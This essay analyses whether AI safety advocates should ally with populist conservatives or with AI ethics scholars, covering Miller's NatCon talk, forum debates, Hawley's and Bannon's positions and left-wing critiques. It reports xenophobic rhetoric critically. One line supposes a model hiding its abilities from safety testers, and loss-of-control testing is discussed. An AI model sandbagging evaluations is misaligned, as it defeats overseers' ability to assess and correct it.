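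Some participants in online debates about AI safety think any issue that becomes prominent in a two-party system will become partisan, whatever its advocates do. They would rather keep AI out of the news so that legislators can quietly agree on useful bills. It is probably too late for that, because legislators have noticed voters' concern about AI. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with the poll, because people can care about an issue without changing which party they vote for.

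The argument against tying AI safety to one party is also a reason for advocates to limit how closely they align with conservatives. If AI safety became a cause of the nationalist right, Democrats, who will control Congress from January, would have the same reason to reject it that Republicans have now.

### Agreement on one aim

When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether AI safety had to ally with the speakers at Miller's conference, another replied that it did, but that allies need not be friends, and gave the example of the United States allying with the Soviet Union against Hitler. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a broad coalition requires ideological discomfort, and that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists to fight Putin.

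The defeat of the moratorium is better evidence than either analogy. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), the Republicans who opposed it before the 99 to 1 vote argued that it would endanger jobs, infringe states' rights and let deepfakes spread. None of these arguments requires a belief in superintelligence, but the votes still helped safety groups that wanted to save state laws on advanced AI.

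The wartime analogy also implies a risk that its author did not mention. The United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together, but the victory left Stalin in control of half of Europe. An alliance formed for one purpose can strengthen a partner in everything else it pursues, and AI ethics scholars fear something close to this.

The commentator Anton Leicht raised another danger, telling Transformer that a popular movement that took up everyone's complaints could end up dropping extinction risk, which ought to be its central concern. Restrictions on data centres and child-safety laws can attract popular support, he argued, but do not necessarily make good policy. He thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

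McCoy, then still at Humans First, answered that Congress would legislate on AI in any case and that organised groups of voters would shape the result. He argued that AI safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone. Extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so advocates may need to join with other causes to get it into a bill. Both men have a point, but Humans First later turned to data centres and visa restrictions, which supports Leicht's view.

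### The weight of extinction

The last argument is about how much is at stake. Suppose an advocate believes that working with conservatives would lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average, before counting future generations. Someone who reasons this way will accept allies who make them very uncomfortable.

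The risk of extinction will not persuade people who consider it remote to ally with populist conservatives, and they have good reason to object more strongly to such an alliance. The LessWrong user dr_s made this point in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a thread about the conference. Dr_s allowed that survival might matter more "even than liberal democracy", but thought an alliance with Trump's movement could be distasteful to anyone who did not rate the danger highly and was not "proportionately desperate". Dr_s opposed the alliance even if survival did matter more, mainly because the movement's views could change whenever Trump's did, and would rather have worked with the Catholic Church.

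Dr_s agreed with Miller that survival takes priority but still rejected Miller's conclusion, so they disagreed about what the alliance would achieve. High stakes cannot settle that disagreement, because multiplying by the whole human population makes the answer larger without showing whether it is positive or negative. If the same advocate is wrong, and the alliance turns AI safety into a partisan cause that raises the risk by one in a thousand, the calculation gives eight million lives lost.

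### Miller's talk to national conservatives

Miller's talk at the National Conservatism conference (NatCon) is the fullest public example of an AI safety advocate trying to put these arguments into practice. The conference met in Washington in early September 2025 with about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. Miller calls it the intellectual vanguard of American conservatism and notes that JD Vance rose partly through speeches there. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* describes it as a premier event for a "postliberal right" that wants to return to "Old World ethnocentric nationalism".

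Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He argued that artificial superintelligence would ruin five things his audience cared about:

- **Survival:** systems that nobody can understand or control might exterminate humanity. Miller put his own estimate of that chance at well over 50 per cent.
- **Education:** students already use AI to avoid learning, and AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area.
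- **Work:** machines would learn every new job faster than people could, leaving families permanently dependent on welfare.
- **Marriage:** after an artificial partner that seemed to know everything, no human being would seem attractive enough to marry.
- **Religion:** developers who despise traditional faith want to build a substitute god.

He spent little time on extinction because he had found that many people thought it too speculative or too distant. Most of the talk described what would happen if the industry's plans succeeded.

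In the part about work, Miller compared AI systems to immigrants. He said that national conservatives want strong borders, yet the administration was neglecting "our digital borders against invasion by alien intelligences". AI systems, he said, would take Americans' jobs, would not assimilate and would not be Christian or Jewish, and anyone worried about immigrants "out-breeding our native populations" should consider how fast an AI can copy itself. Advocates can argue against superintelligence without this comparison, because a machine that can do every job threatens workers whatever they think about immigration. Miller used it to connect an unfamiliar fear to a familiar one, and so endorsed the fear of immigrants. Many people on the left, and most AI ethics scholars, would refuse to join a campaign that used this language.

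He ended by calling for an immediate worldwide halt. He said this would require regulations and treaties, as well as a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He urged conservatives to treat ASI developers as traitors to their species, nation and faith, and as threats to their children.

Miller answered the objection that China would build superintelligence anyway by saying that both countries were racing off the same cliff. He argued that once they understood this, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban, because secretly building superintelligence would be suicide. This reasoning holds if both governments are nearly certain of disaster. But Miller had earlier compared development to Russian roulette and said that experts disagreed about whether the revolver held one round or five. A government that believed it held one might accept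 a one-in-six chance of catastrophe for a five-in-six chance of lasting supremacy. That government would have a reason to cheat, so a ban would need inspection and enforcement.

Miller thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions and interest from conservative media. His audience hardly needed persuading to distrust AI companies. The Verge, quoted in the LessWrong thread, reported that nearly all the speakers were deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Michael Toscano, who later signed the Humans First letter, even suggested working with labour unions. Miller could add a warning about losing control of AI, but he chose to spend most of his time on other subjects.

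That choice has a drawback, because some of the harms Miller described could be remedied without making AI safer. A company could answer the complaint about education by selling a tutor that taught Christian values. Miller advises a start-up whose AI matches people who want marriage and children, and he presented it as an acceptable use of the technology. A listener who mainly objected to chatbots' politics might be satisfied with more conservative ones. Miller's arguments about survival and work are more durable because they depend on what the systems can do, regardless of who builds them.

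### Sotala's objection

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, commented under Miller's text that he had expected to approve of it strongly. He welcomed appealing to conservatives in language and values they appreciate, but found that much of the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the people around forums such as LessWrong, alongside technology investors and developers as believers in a cult of superintelligence. Sotala expected the talk to lead sympathetic listeners to discount many of the people who had worked hardest on technical safety and AI policy.

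Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough. He called moral stigma "the main lever of social power that we have". He saw no chance that technical safety research would slow AI development, and said that companies often used it to look responsible while they continued that development. He wrote that much of the rationalist and effective altruist community was naive and was letting the industry manipulate it.

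This explains why Miller would attack safety researchers inside AI companies, who make those companies look respectable, but not why he named Rationalists as a group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has campaigned for a halt as strict as the one Miller wants. A conservative legislator who believed the speech would distrust Yudkowsky's allies, who have spent years working out how a halt might work. Miller may be right about stigma, but some of the people he targeted are on his own side.

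### Conservatives or "fairness and bias people"

Participants in the LessWrong thread also disagreed about which possible partners had more in common with AI safety. One sceptic asked, "Ally on what issues exactly?" The sceptic thought that the speakers at NatCon wanted protection from AI for the same reasons that they wanted protection from immigration and trade, and that they would not support technical safety research, defensive technologies or policies for a world in which governments and companies no longer need people's labour.

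A second participant counted eleven concerns in The Verge's article. Only two, mass unemployment and a welfare system that Miller had called communism, seemed protectionist. The others included addiction to chatbots, children no longer learning to think, and rule by unelected technology executives. This left much to agree on, especially that Silicon Valley should not hold unaccountable power and that the country should not destroy everything to beat China. An alliance with conservatives therefore looked more workable than one with "the fairness and bias people", meaning roughly AI ethics scholars, and conservatives had far more power.

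The sceptic replied that only two of the eleven concerns, resisting an arms race and restraining large companies, had much to do with AI safety. Both already had bipartisan support and strong support from AI ethics scholars. In the sceptic's view, conservatives would be useful only as "tie-breakers" in single campaigns such as the one against the moratorium, while fairness researchers could support technical safety work, as some already had. The sceptic argued that preferring the group with fewer shared aims was political bias. Others in the thread would accept anyone who agreed to stop the development of AI that matches human abilities, whatever the reason.

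Comparing what each group has since demanded is more useful than counting complaints, because two people can share a complaint and want opposite remedies. Bannon and Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, Hawley introduced a bill on testing for loss of control, and Humans First asked that dangerous models require government approval. These demands go well beyond protecting jobs, so the sceptic underestimated the conservatives. Among AI ethics scholars and institutes, Gebru and her co-authors rejected even a six-month pause in 2023, and neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, although Meredith Whittaker did.

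The sceptic's case is stronger on everything except a halt. AI ethics scholars have long wanted outside scrutiny of AI systems, openness about training data and legal accountability for companies, and safety groups want versions of all three. The sceptic also doubted that nationalists would support controlling computing power internationally with China. A year later, Bannon proposed a technology blockade and Sanders proposed a treaty. Advocates who want only a ban on superintelligence have found more public support among populist conservatives, but those who want a full set of rules for AI companies have more in common with AI ethics scholars.

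The sceptic was right to call populist conservatives "tie-breakers", but the word need not be dismissive, since four of them could decide the moratorium vote in 2025 and four could bring a bill to a vote in 2027. Both participants described the balance of power as it stood in September 2025. AI ethics groups have few allies in the White House, but the Democrats who listen to them will soon write the bills in Congress.

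### Courting both sides equally

Another participant in the thread agreed that AI safety advocates should work with partisan groups on particular laws, but wanted them to keep repeating that the issue was larger than party politics. The participant said advocates should be just as happy to work with AI ethics scholars on the left as with AI sceptics on the right, and noted that opposition to chemical and biological weapons has long been largely nonpartisan in the United States. Others have suggested practical ways to keep the issue from becoming associated with any one group, such as expert statements with signatories from both parties.

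This approach avoids the bias that the sceptic complained about, and it suits a divided government better than allying with only one side. From January, a federal AI bill will need Democratic committee chairs to take it up, four Republican senators to let it reach a vote, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

Winning support from both the left and the right is hard because the two audiences respond to different things and each can hear what advocates tell the other. Miller's comparison of AI with immigrants might win applause at NatCon but alienate people at the AI Now Institute. Humans First tried to run left and right coalitions under one name and gave up within months. Chemical weapons are also an easier case than AI, since no large American industry depends on selling them.

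One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a looser arrangement in which left-wing and right-wing advocates support each other without coordinating closely or pretending to hold each other's views. Separate groups can then speak honestly to their own side and work together on particular bills. Hawley and Blumenthal, the sponsors of the evaluation bill, already work this way. They agree about testing advanced AI but still vote with their own parties on most other issues.

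## What populist conservatives want from AI policy

Conservatives' reasons for wanting to restrain AI will partly determine whether these partnerships can last beyond a few bills. In speeches and essays they appeal to humanity's place in God's creation, the protection of families, the value of work, and the nation's right to govern its most powerful companies. Some of these reasons support limits on the most advanced systems, while others support rules for chatbots or demands about the political opinions in models' output, which would do little about catastrophic risk.

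### Humanity's place in creation

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the unease on the right is really about "man's place in the cosmos". He described an evangelical view that God made people in his image and gave them a special position on earth that nothing else should take.

Joe Allen made a harsher charge, telling Woolf that AI developers were engaged in one of the most blasphemous projects imaginable because they wanted to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". In March 2026 he spoke at First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose leader is a longtime ally of Trump. According to Gold's CNN profile, *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, he told several hundred parishioners that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI. He complained that people treat AI as a god that knows better than they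 do what is good and true, when it is only a tool.

The policy that follows most directly is a ban on superintelligence, which many AI safety advocates also want. But the Statement on Superintelligence would eventually let development resume, whereas someone who shares Allen's view would think that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence usurps God's place. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* makes a similar secular argument that moral and cultural harms would follow even if developers could guarantee safety. Religious opponents may therefore be firm allies for a halt, but they would probably oppose the safe superintelligence that some AI safety researchers hope to build eventually.

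Other Christians think the fear of replacement rests on a mistake. The Patriot Post's *What Artificial Intelligence Can't Replace* argues that human worth comes from the image of God, not from intelligence or productivity, so no machine could surpass humanity in the sense that matters. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* argues that technologists and some of their Christian critics both mistakenly place people and machines on a single scale, an error it calls "commensurability". If this is right, building a very capable machine need not be blasphemous, and the religious case for a ban is weaker. This does not affect the argument about extinction, because a machine without a soul could still kill people.

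Clergy have also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly," not slowed. A year later, the pastors who signed the Humans First letter wanted mandatory vetting, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026).

The religious argument overlaps with AI ethics. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, uses Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL to name the ideology behind the race to general AI. Evangelicals object to that ideology mainly because they see it as a false religion. But the acronym also covers effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, so a pastor who accepts the label could support a ban on superintelligence and still distrust many of the people campaigning for one.

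### Families and children

Michael Toscano directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies. He told The Daily Signal that technology companies treat AI as something fragile that regulation might damage, whereas he thinks family life and children's well-being are what need protecting. He proposed a federal working group on technology and the family, and a council through which religious Americans could advise Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Both bodies would give families and churches a say in policy that companies now largely shape, but neither would restrict any AI system.

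Hawley wants stricter measures. In his June 2026 op-ed, he argued that the most dangerous place for AI was "your child's bedroom", ahead of the boardroom and the battlefield. His GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved 22 to 0 in April, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm.

Rules like these, which limit some uses of AI, could save lives without reducing the chance that developers lose control of an advanced system, because a company could keep every minor off its chatbot and still train a more powerful model. Most AI safety advocates would rank the dangers differently from Hawley. But he sponsored the evaluation bill, so his concern for children has not replaced his interest in loss of control.

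### Work and wages

Some technology leaders have proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as an answer to mass unemployment. Hawley (2026) rejected the idea in *Hawley Op-Ed*, writing, "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." He objected because he sees work as a calling through which people support their families, build communities and earn a place in society.

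Hawley's own remedies are more modest. He wants the government to find out what is happening in the job market and pay to help workers adapt. KCUR's *Missouri Sen. Josh Hawley sponsors bill to track layoffs from artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a bill that would require the Labor Department to count jobs lost to AI. He also sponsors the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out negotiations with unions. The House passed it in June 2026, shortly before he addressed the Teamsters' convention, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). These aims are close to those of AI ethics scholars, who also want protection for workers and limits on corporate power.

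Local anger about data centres fits the same argument. Hawley wrote about Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, where the council approved a $6 billion data centre despite residents' questions about electricity and water. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was seeking re-election. Hawley wants laws that make companies supply their own power and protect household electricity rates and local water. Such laws would make computing power more expensive, which might slow development a little, but they would not restrict what a company trains once it has met these requirements.

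Hawley's rejection of a basic income becomes harder to defend as AI gets more capable. Retraining can help a call-centre worker if there is another job for her to do. If machines could do nearly every job, she would need an income from something other than work, or the government would have to stop companies from building the machines. Hawley's view of work could lead him to support stopping them, but in the op-ed he called AI a tool that people could use for good or ill and did not propose a halt. AI safety advocates who hope for advanced but controllable AI would have to disagree with him, since the economy they hope for might need some form of income support.

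### National control and disloyal elites

Bannon's main question about AI is who will be in charge. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he asked whether it would be the American people or the "tech bros". He objects to their beliefs as well as their power. On an episode of *War Room* that Salon quoted in June 2025, he called them "the most irresponsible people" and said they wanted eternal life, money and power and did not believe in the principles of the Judeo-Christian West.

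He also doubts that they put Americans first. In OPB's interview *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), he said his quarrel with Elon Musk had come to a head over H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A year later he accused the "Broligarchs", his name for the technology billionaires, of trying to persuade the government that it was safe to let China have the whole range of American AI technology.

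Senator Josh Hawley gives the argument about power a religious basis. In his September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism conference, excerpted in a release from his office (*ICYMI*, 2025), he said that people are "creatures—not gods". He argued that because there is only one God, Americans allow no class of men to rule over them. He thinks AI, as companies are now developing it, gives more power to people who already have too much.

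Several policies follow from these complaints. Mandatory testing and government approval could reduce catastrophic risk, whatever their supporters' motives. Hawley has also proposed banning trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI development. Restricting China's access could give American developers more time to make their systems safe, but only if they used their lead to do so instead of moving faster. The restrictions would also make the treaty that Bernie Sanders wants harder to negotiate.

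The complaint about disloyalty has a weakness as an argument against superintelligence, because someone who objects only to the builders' loyalties might be content if patriotic Christians built it for the American government. Bannon appears to object to more than that, since he has said nobody can reverse course once AI has gone far enough.

### What models say about politics

Jon Stokes, the technology entrepreneur who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, makes the usual conservative complaint that companies have made chatbots "woke". His main example is an early version of Google's Gemini that would not draw white people. He blames the last stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more answers like those the raters preferred. Stokes compares disputes over this stage to old arguments about which books belong in a library. He quotes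 a paper in which OpenAI acknowledged that the method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

An AI ethics scholar could make the same complaint about a small, unaccountable group choosing a model's values, and then ask for changes that Stokes would call woke. Salvo's *Bot Dreams* describes a broadcast in which Allen attacked Google's staff training on critical race theory, a body of thought about racism in law and institutions, and pointed out that Google itself held enormous power. Allen also shares AI ethics scholars' worry about corporate power, but he uses it against efforts to deal with racism.

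The conflict is sharper over legislation. Mike Davis opposes state rules on algorithmic discrimination, and Blackburn has proposed audits for "anti-conservative bias." Neither his opposition nor her audits would reduce catastrophic risk. A model that gives balanced answers about abortion could still hide its abilities from safety testers.

The table below compares the main demands with the aims of the two camps of AI critics.

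| Demand | Likely effect | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Could reduce catastrophic risk | Strong overlap | Little overlap |
| Require approval before release | Could reduce catastrophic risk | Strong overlap | Some overlap, on outside scrutiny |
| Keep AI technology from China | Depends on how the US uses its lead | Overlap on advanced chips, conflict over a treaty | Little overlap |
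| Penalise chatbots that harm children | Limits some uses | Some overlap | Some overlap, on company liability |
| Count AI layoffs and strengthen unions | Helps workers respond to AI | Little overlap | Strong overlap |
| Audit models for anti-conservative bias | Changes what models say about politics | Little overlap | Conflict |
| End state rules on algorithmic discrimination | Removes limits on some uses | Little overlap | Direct conflict |

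### The tech right's reply

Investors and founders on the right have answers to most of these arguments. *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett 2026) summarises a February 2025 talk in which Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz proposed an alliance between technology and the family. She argued that technology could help parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child a patient, knowledgeable tutor. Her argument about families deserves to be taken seriously, because a parent with a remote job and an inexpensive tutor would have more time with a child and more control over what the child learns. But it does not address the concerns of the parents Hawley invites to testify, whose children came to harm through chatbots.

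Stokes tests the populists' factual claims. He estimates that American data centres use about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater, so it is hard to believe that they are draining the country's supply, though a single large site could still strain a small town's. He estimates that AI uses about 0.8 per cent of the country's electricity, and points out that household bills were rising long before ChatGPT. He is more concerned about future demand, citing a projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. He largely agrees with Bannon about jobs. His own company has stopped hiring programmers below the most senior grades because AI tools do the work of whole teams of junior programmers.

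Stokes, who supports AI that anyone can run and modify, also makes a strong argument about power. He thinks the largest laboratories warn about dangerous models partly so that governments will trust nobody else to build them. A licensing system could have that result. Google can afford the lawyers and tests that approval would require, but a start-up might not, so a rule that Bannon supports to weaken the technology billionaires could protect them from competition. Legislators can reduce this danger by covering only the most expensive models, as Hawley's evaluation bill does. But Stokes does not believe in superintelligence, and spreading AI widely is much less attractive to someone who thinks one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

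The tech right's answer about the nation has two parts, the first of which is a call for technologists to serve their country. In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the data company Palantir agree with the critics that Silicon Valley has lost its moral purpose, and they want it to work closely with the government on defence, medicine and other national needs. Ehrett finds this appealing but self-serving, since Palantir sells to the government. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) quotes Bannon calling the company "really the villain" in AI.

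The other part is competition with China. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, told an audience in September 2026 that the country should err on the side of innovation to stay ahead (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). A former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed replied that this was a false argument. Ehrett similarly objects that nobody has defined what winning the race would mean, whereas the race to the Moon had an obvious end. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't answer Arrington's worry. If the United States alone stopped building advanced AI, China could continue, and populists who reject a treaty have only a technology blockade to prevent that.

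Some conservatives think the two sides still need each other. A writer in City Journal revived the "fusionism" of Frank Meyer, who argued in the 1960s that conservatism depends on both liberty and virtue. Meyer's alliance stayed together largely because its members had a common enemy. First Things' *A New Fusionism* had identified the liberal establishment as a common enemy for technology billionaires and social conservatives. Their shared dislike of liberal institutions helped elect Trump, but it doesn't help them settle whether a company should be allowed to replace most workers.

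### The argument among conservatives in 2026

By the summer of 2026, John Ehrett thought the partnership was dead. He argued in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, that it failed because its members had incompatible ideas of what a person is. He borrowed the economist Thomas Sowell's idea of a "constrained vision", in which people are finite and belong to particular families and places. In his view, AI's promoters imagine that people can become anything.

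Ehrett illustrated the practical side of the dispute with a story about a prominent investor who promised that AI would create many new small businesses. Ehrett followed him into the hallway to ask what kind, and after a pause the investor suggested companies that would replace call centres. Ehrett thought of a single mother who loses her call-centre job and needs another one at once, long before any basic income might arrive. He still regretted the end of the alliance, because it might have directed innovation towards specific goals such as curing cancer.

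The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* seeks a position between rejecting new machines (Luddism) and unrestrained acceleration. It argues that the people who build AI "should be heard" but should not govern. Its proposals include human judgment in decisions about liberty and livelihood, audits of AI systems that exercise public power, and local consent for data centres. AI ethics scholars have long asked for similar safeguards on automated decisions. The essay is less favourable to AI safety, warning the right against creating a "safety bureaucracy".

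In September the same magazine published *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), which took catastrophe more seriously. It called for a political response after Jacob Coxon, 27, left his job at Anthropic because he believed the company's work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of such a disaster above 10 per cent. Nicastro complained that the White House had responded by talking about beating China and had begun to blame effective altruism for every doubt about AI. His argument rests on what people inside the industry expect, so it is closer to the AI safety case than most conservative writing on AI.

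An essay in Chronicles, a magazine of the nationalist right, had been more fatalistic in late 2025. It argued that nobody could stop AI and that conservatives should try to limit the damage. It also complained that populists avoided criticising JD Vance, whom it called the movement's "heir apparent" and placed firmly on the side of the accelerationists. A ban on superintelligence would have little appeal to readers who believe AI can't be stopped. If the essay is right about Vance, replacing Trump with him might not change White House policy.

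Allen debated Palantir's Joe Lonsdale in Dallas on 9 September 2026, at an event Semafor describes as a chance for the new right to argue about issues that divide it. Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that would take Americans' jobs, extending a comparison Geoffrey Miller had made a year earlier. When Lonsdale asked what he had against data centres, Allen attacked Muslims. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* reports that he compared a data centre to a neighbourhood mosque full of people who "don't want the same future I do".

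Lonsdale said that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that hostility to AI and surveillance was partly a manipulation by the left. Allen rejected this, citing Francis Ford Coppola's 1974 film *The Conversation* as evidence that Americans had feared surveillance for decades. Gizmodo's reporter, who was not in the room, judged from the applause that the audience was about evenly divided at first and favoured Allen by the end. The reaction of a crowd at a hard-right event is weak evidence of what Republicans in general think.

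Allen also criticised images Trump had posted of himself with robots. He said Americans who saw them would reasonably suspect that robot soldiers "will not always be pointed outward". Many civil-liberties campaigners also fear that military technology will be turned on citizens at home, but Allen voiced this fear in the same debate in which he used Muslims as his example of a threat.

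## What AI ethics scholars object to

AI ethics scholars have written much about the AI safety movement and about the technology industry's support for Trump, but little about the partnership between safety groups and populist conservatives. The most direct response is *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of the podcast hosted by the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR. On 4 May 2026 they discussed clips from a panel on the "existential threat" of AI that Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before. In one clip, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute welcomed what he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and Hanna's reaction was "endless screaming".

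Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher at Northeastern University, agreed that people across the political spectrum think it would be bad if a superintelligence wiped out humanity. But she called the danger "made up" and said she did not know what Bannon really thought about it. Sanders troubled her more. She thought too many people in Washington had come to believe that progressives should befriend effective altruists because both oppose the tech right, which she called the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Effective altruists' funding of congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks had helped this view spread.

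When AI ethics scholars discuss these alliances, they usually warn the left about AI safety groups, as Maréchal did. They have said much less about whether safety groups should work with Bannon or Hawley. Émile Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, does not appear to have addressed the partnership. Several of their arguments are still relevant to it.

### Working with Trump's government

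On the day of the recording, Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, accused much of her profession of behaving as though the United States were still a functioning democracy. She argued that experts still judge each proposal on its merits without asking what Trump's government and its friends in Silicon Valley would do with it. She called this "appeasement at best, and fascist collaboration at worst".

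She argues that the effect of a rule depends on who enforces it and what other protections exist. Her main example is online age checks, which she thinks people could sensibly debate under a government that protected their data, but should reject under this one. A position that was defensible in 2015 may therefore be indefensible now, even though the proposal is the same.

Maréchal's essay does not mention Bannon, Hawley, the Statement on Superintelligence or the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It condemns by name technology leaders who support Trump, including Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and David Sacks, and Bannon attacks several of the same men. So Maréchal has not accused AI safety groups of collaborating with fascists by signing alongside Bannon, although her closing question, "which side are you on?", nearly rules out working with one part of Trump's movement against another.

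Some of the laws that safety groups want do worse on her test. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let Trump's energy department demand the code and weights of the most powerful models. The Humans First letter asked Trump's government to decide which dangerous models companies may release. An administration with that power could delay a model from a company that had offended the president and approve one from a rival that had donated to him.

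*Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) recounts how Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to it. Anthropic had objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". If the Pentagon could also have blocked Anthropic's next model on safety grounds, the company would have had much more to lose by refusing.

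Safety advocates can answer that a bad regulator is better than none if the alternative is extinction, and that good design limits abuse. The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated would have let companies challenge a decision in court. But a court case takes time, and a company that would fall six months behind a rival may prefer to do what the president wants. Maréchal's argument is therefore a good reason to care about who does the testing, and it applies whether or not superintelligence is possible.

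Neither she nor Bender and Hanna develop the more familiar charge that the coalition makes Bannon respectable. The argument would be that when newspapers print his name beside those of Nobel laureates, readers who knew him as a campaigner against immigration start to see him as a responsible voice on technology. He can then use that reputation for other purposes. A critic could point to the September assembly in Washington, where Bannon spoke directly after Sanders and praised him.

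Catherine Bracy provides the fullest reply from the left. She heads TechEquity, which leads a Californian coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups from labour, civil rights, consumer protection and other fields. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy describes attending the New Orleans meeting. She had never met 97 per cent of the people in the room, yet found they were "remarkably aligned". A mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved her to tears. Bracy went home wondering why she had not known these people and their organisations existed.

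She also writes that the most compelling argument for regulating AI she had heard came from Bannon, in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. In her account, the right reaches people by talking about their children, their relationships and their sense of self, while the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism". Bannon's part of the coalition is already building its own programme. If she is right, progressives who stay away will not reduce Bannon's influence, because he already has an audience and they would be leaving the subject to him.

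This is a good answer to people who want the left to boycott such meetings, but it is less helpful to a safety group deciding whether to back a particular bill. The Declaration itself is fairly easy to defend against Maréchal because it gives the president no power. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, one of its principles requires democratic support for major changes to work and society, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Its signers include Protect Democracy, an organisation that exists to resist authoritarian government in the United States.

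### TESCREAL and its roots in eugenics

Other scholars object to what they think AI safety advocates believe. The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, which Gebru and Torres list roughly in the order in which they arose. The descriptions here follow those in Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely or become far more intelligent.
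- **Extropianism:** humanity should settle space and create, or turn into, many kinds of posthuman mind.
- **Singularitarianism:** people will build a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- **Cosmism:** nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- **Effective altruism:** the attempt to do as much good as possible by using evidence and calculation.
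- **Longtermism:** the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The acronym began as a convenience. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they and Gebru kept having to connect one person to several ideologies in drafts of their paper. Torres gave the example of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found longtermism, had close ties to the rationalists, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle". According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the pair published their argument in 2024 to explain why companies are spending billions to build general AI.

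They argue that these ideologies have their roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children, while transhumanists want to improve it with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who helped popularise the word "transhumanism", was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Followers of the newer ideologies in the bundle also envision machines that surpass people altogether. In this account, these movements share a habit of ranking minds by intelligence and looking forward to a future in which the higher ones replace the lower.

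Gebru applies this to AI safety partly because of Bostrom's own record. In an older series of posts, she pointed to an email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. She considered his later apology even worse. She exaggerated when she said that he had spent his entire career warning about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people have more children and so lower the population's intelligence. He listed them briefly in his 2002 paper on existential risks and argued that other developments would make them irrelevant long before they had much effect. Still, a Black scholar can reasonably ask why a field concerned with humanity's survival listed them at all.

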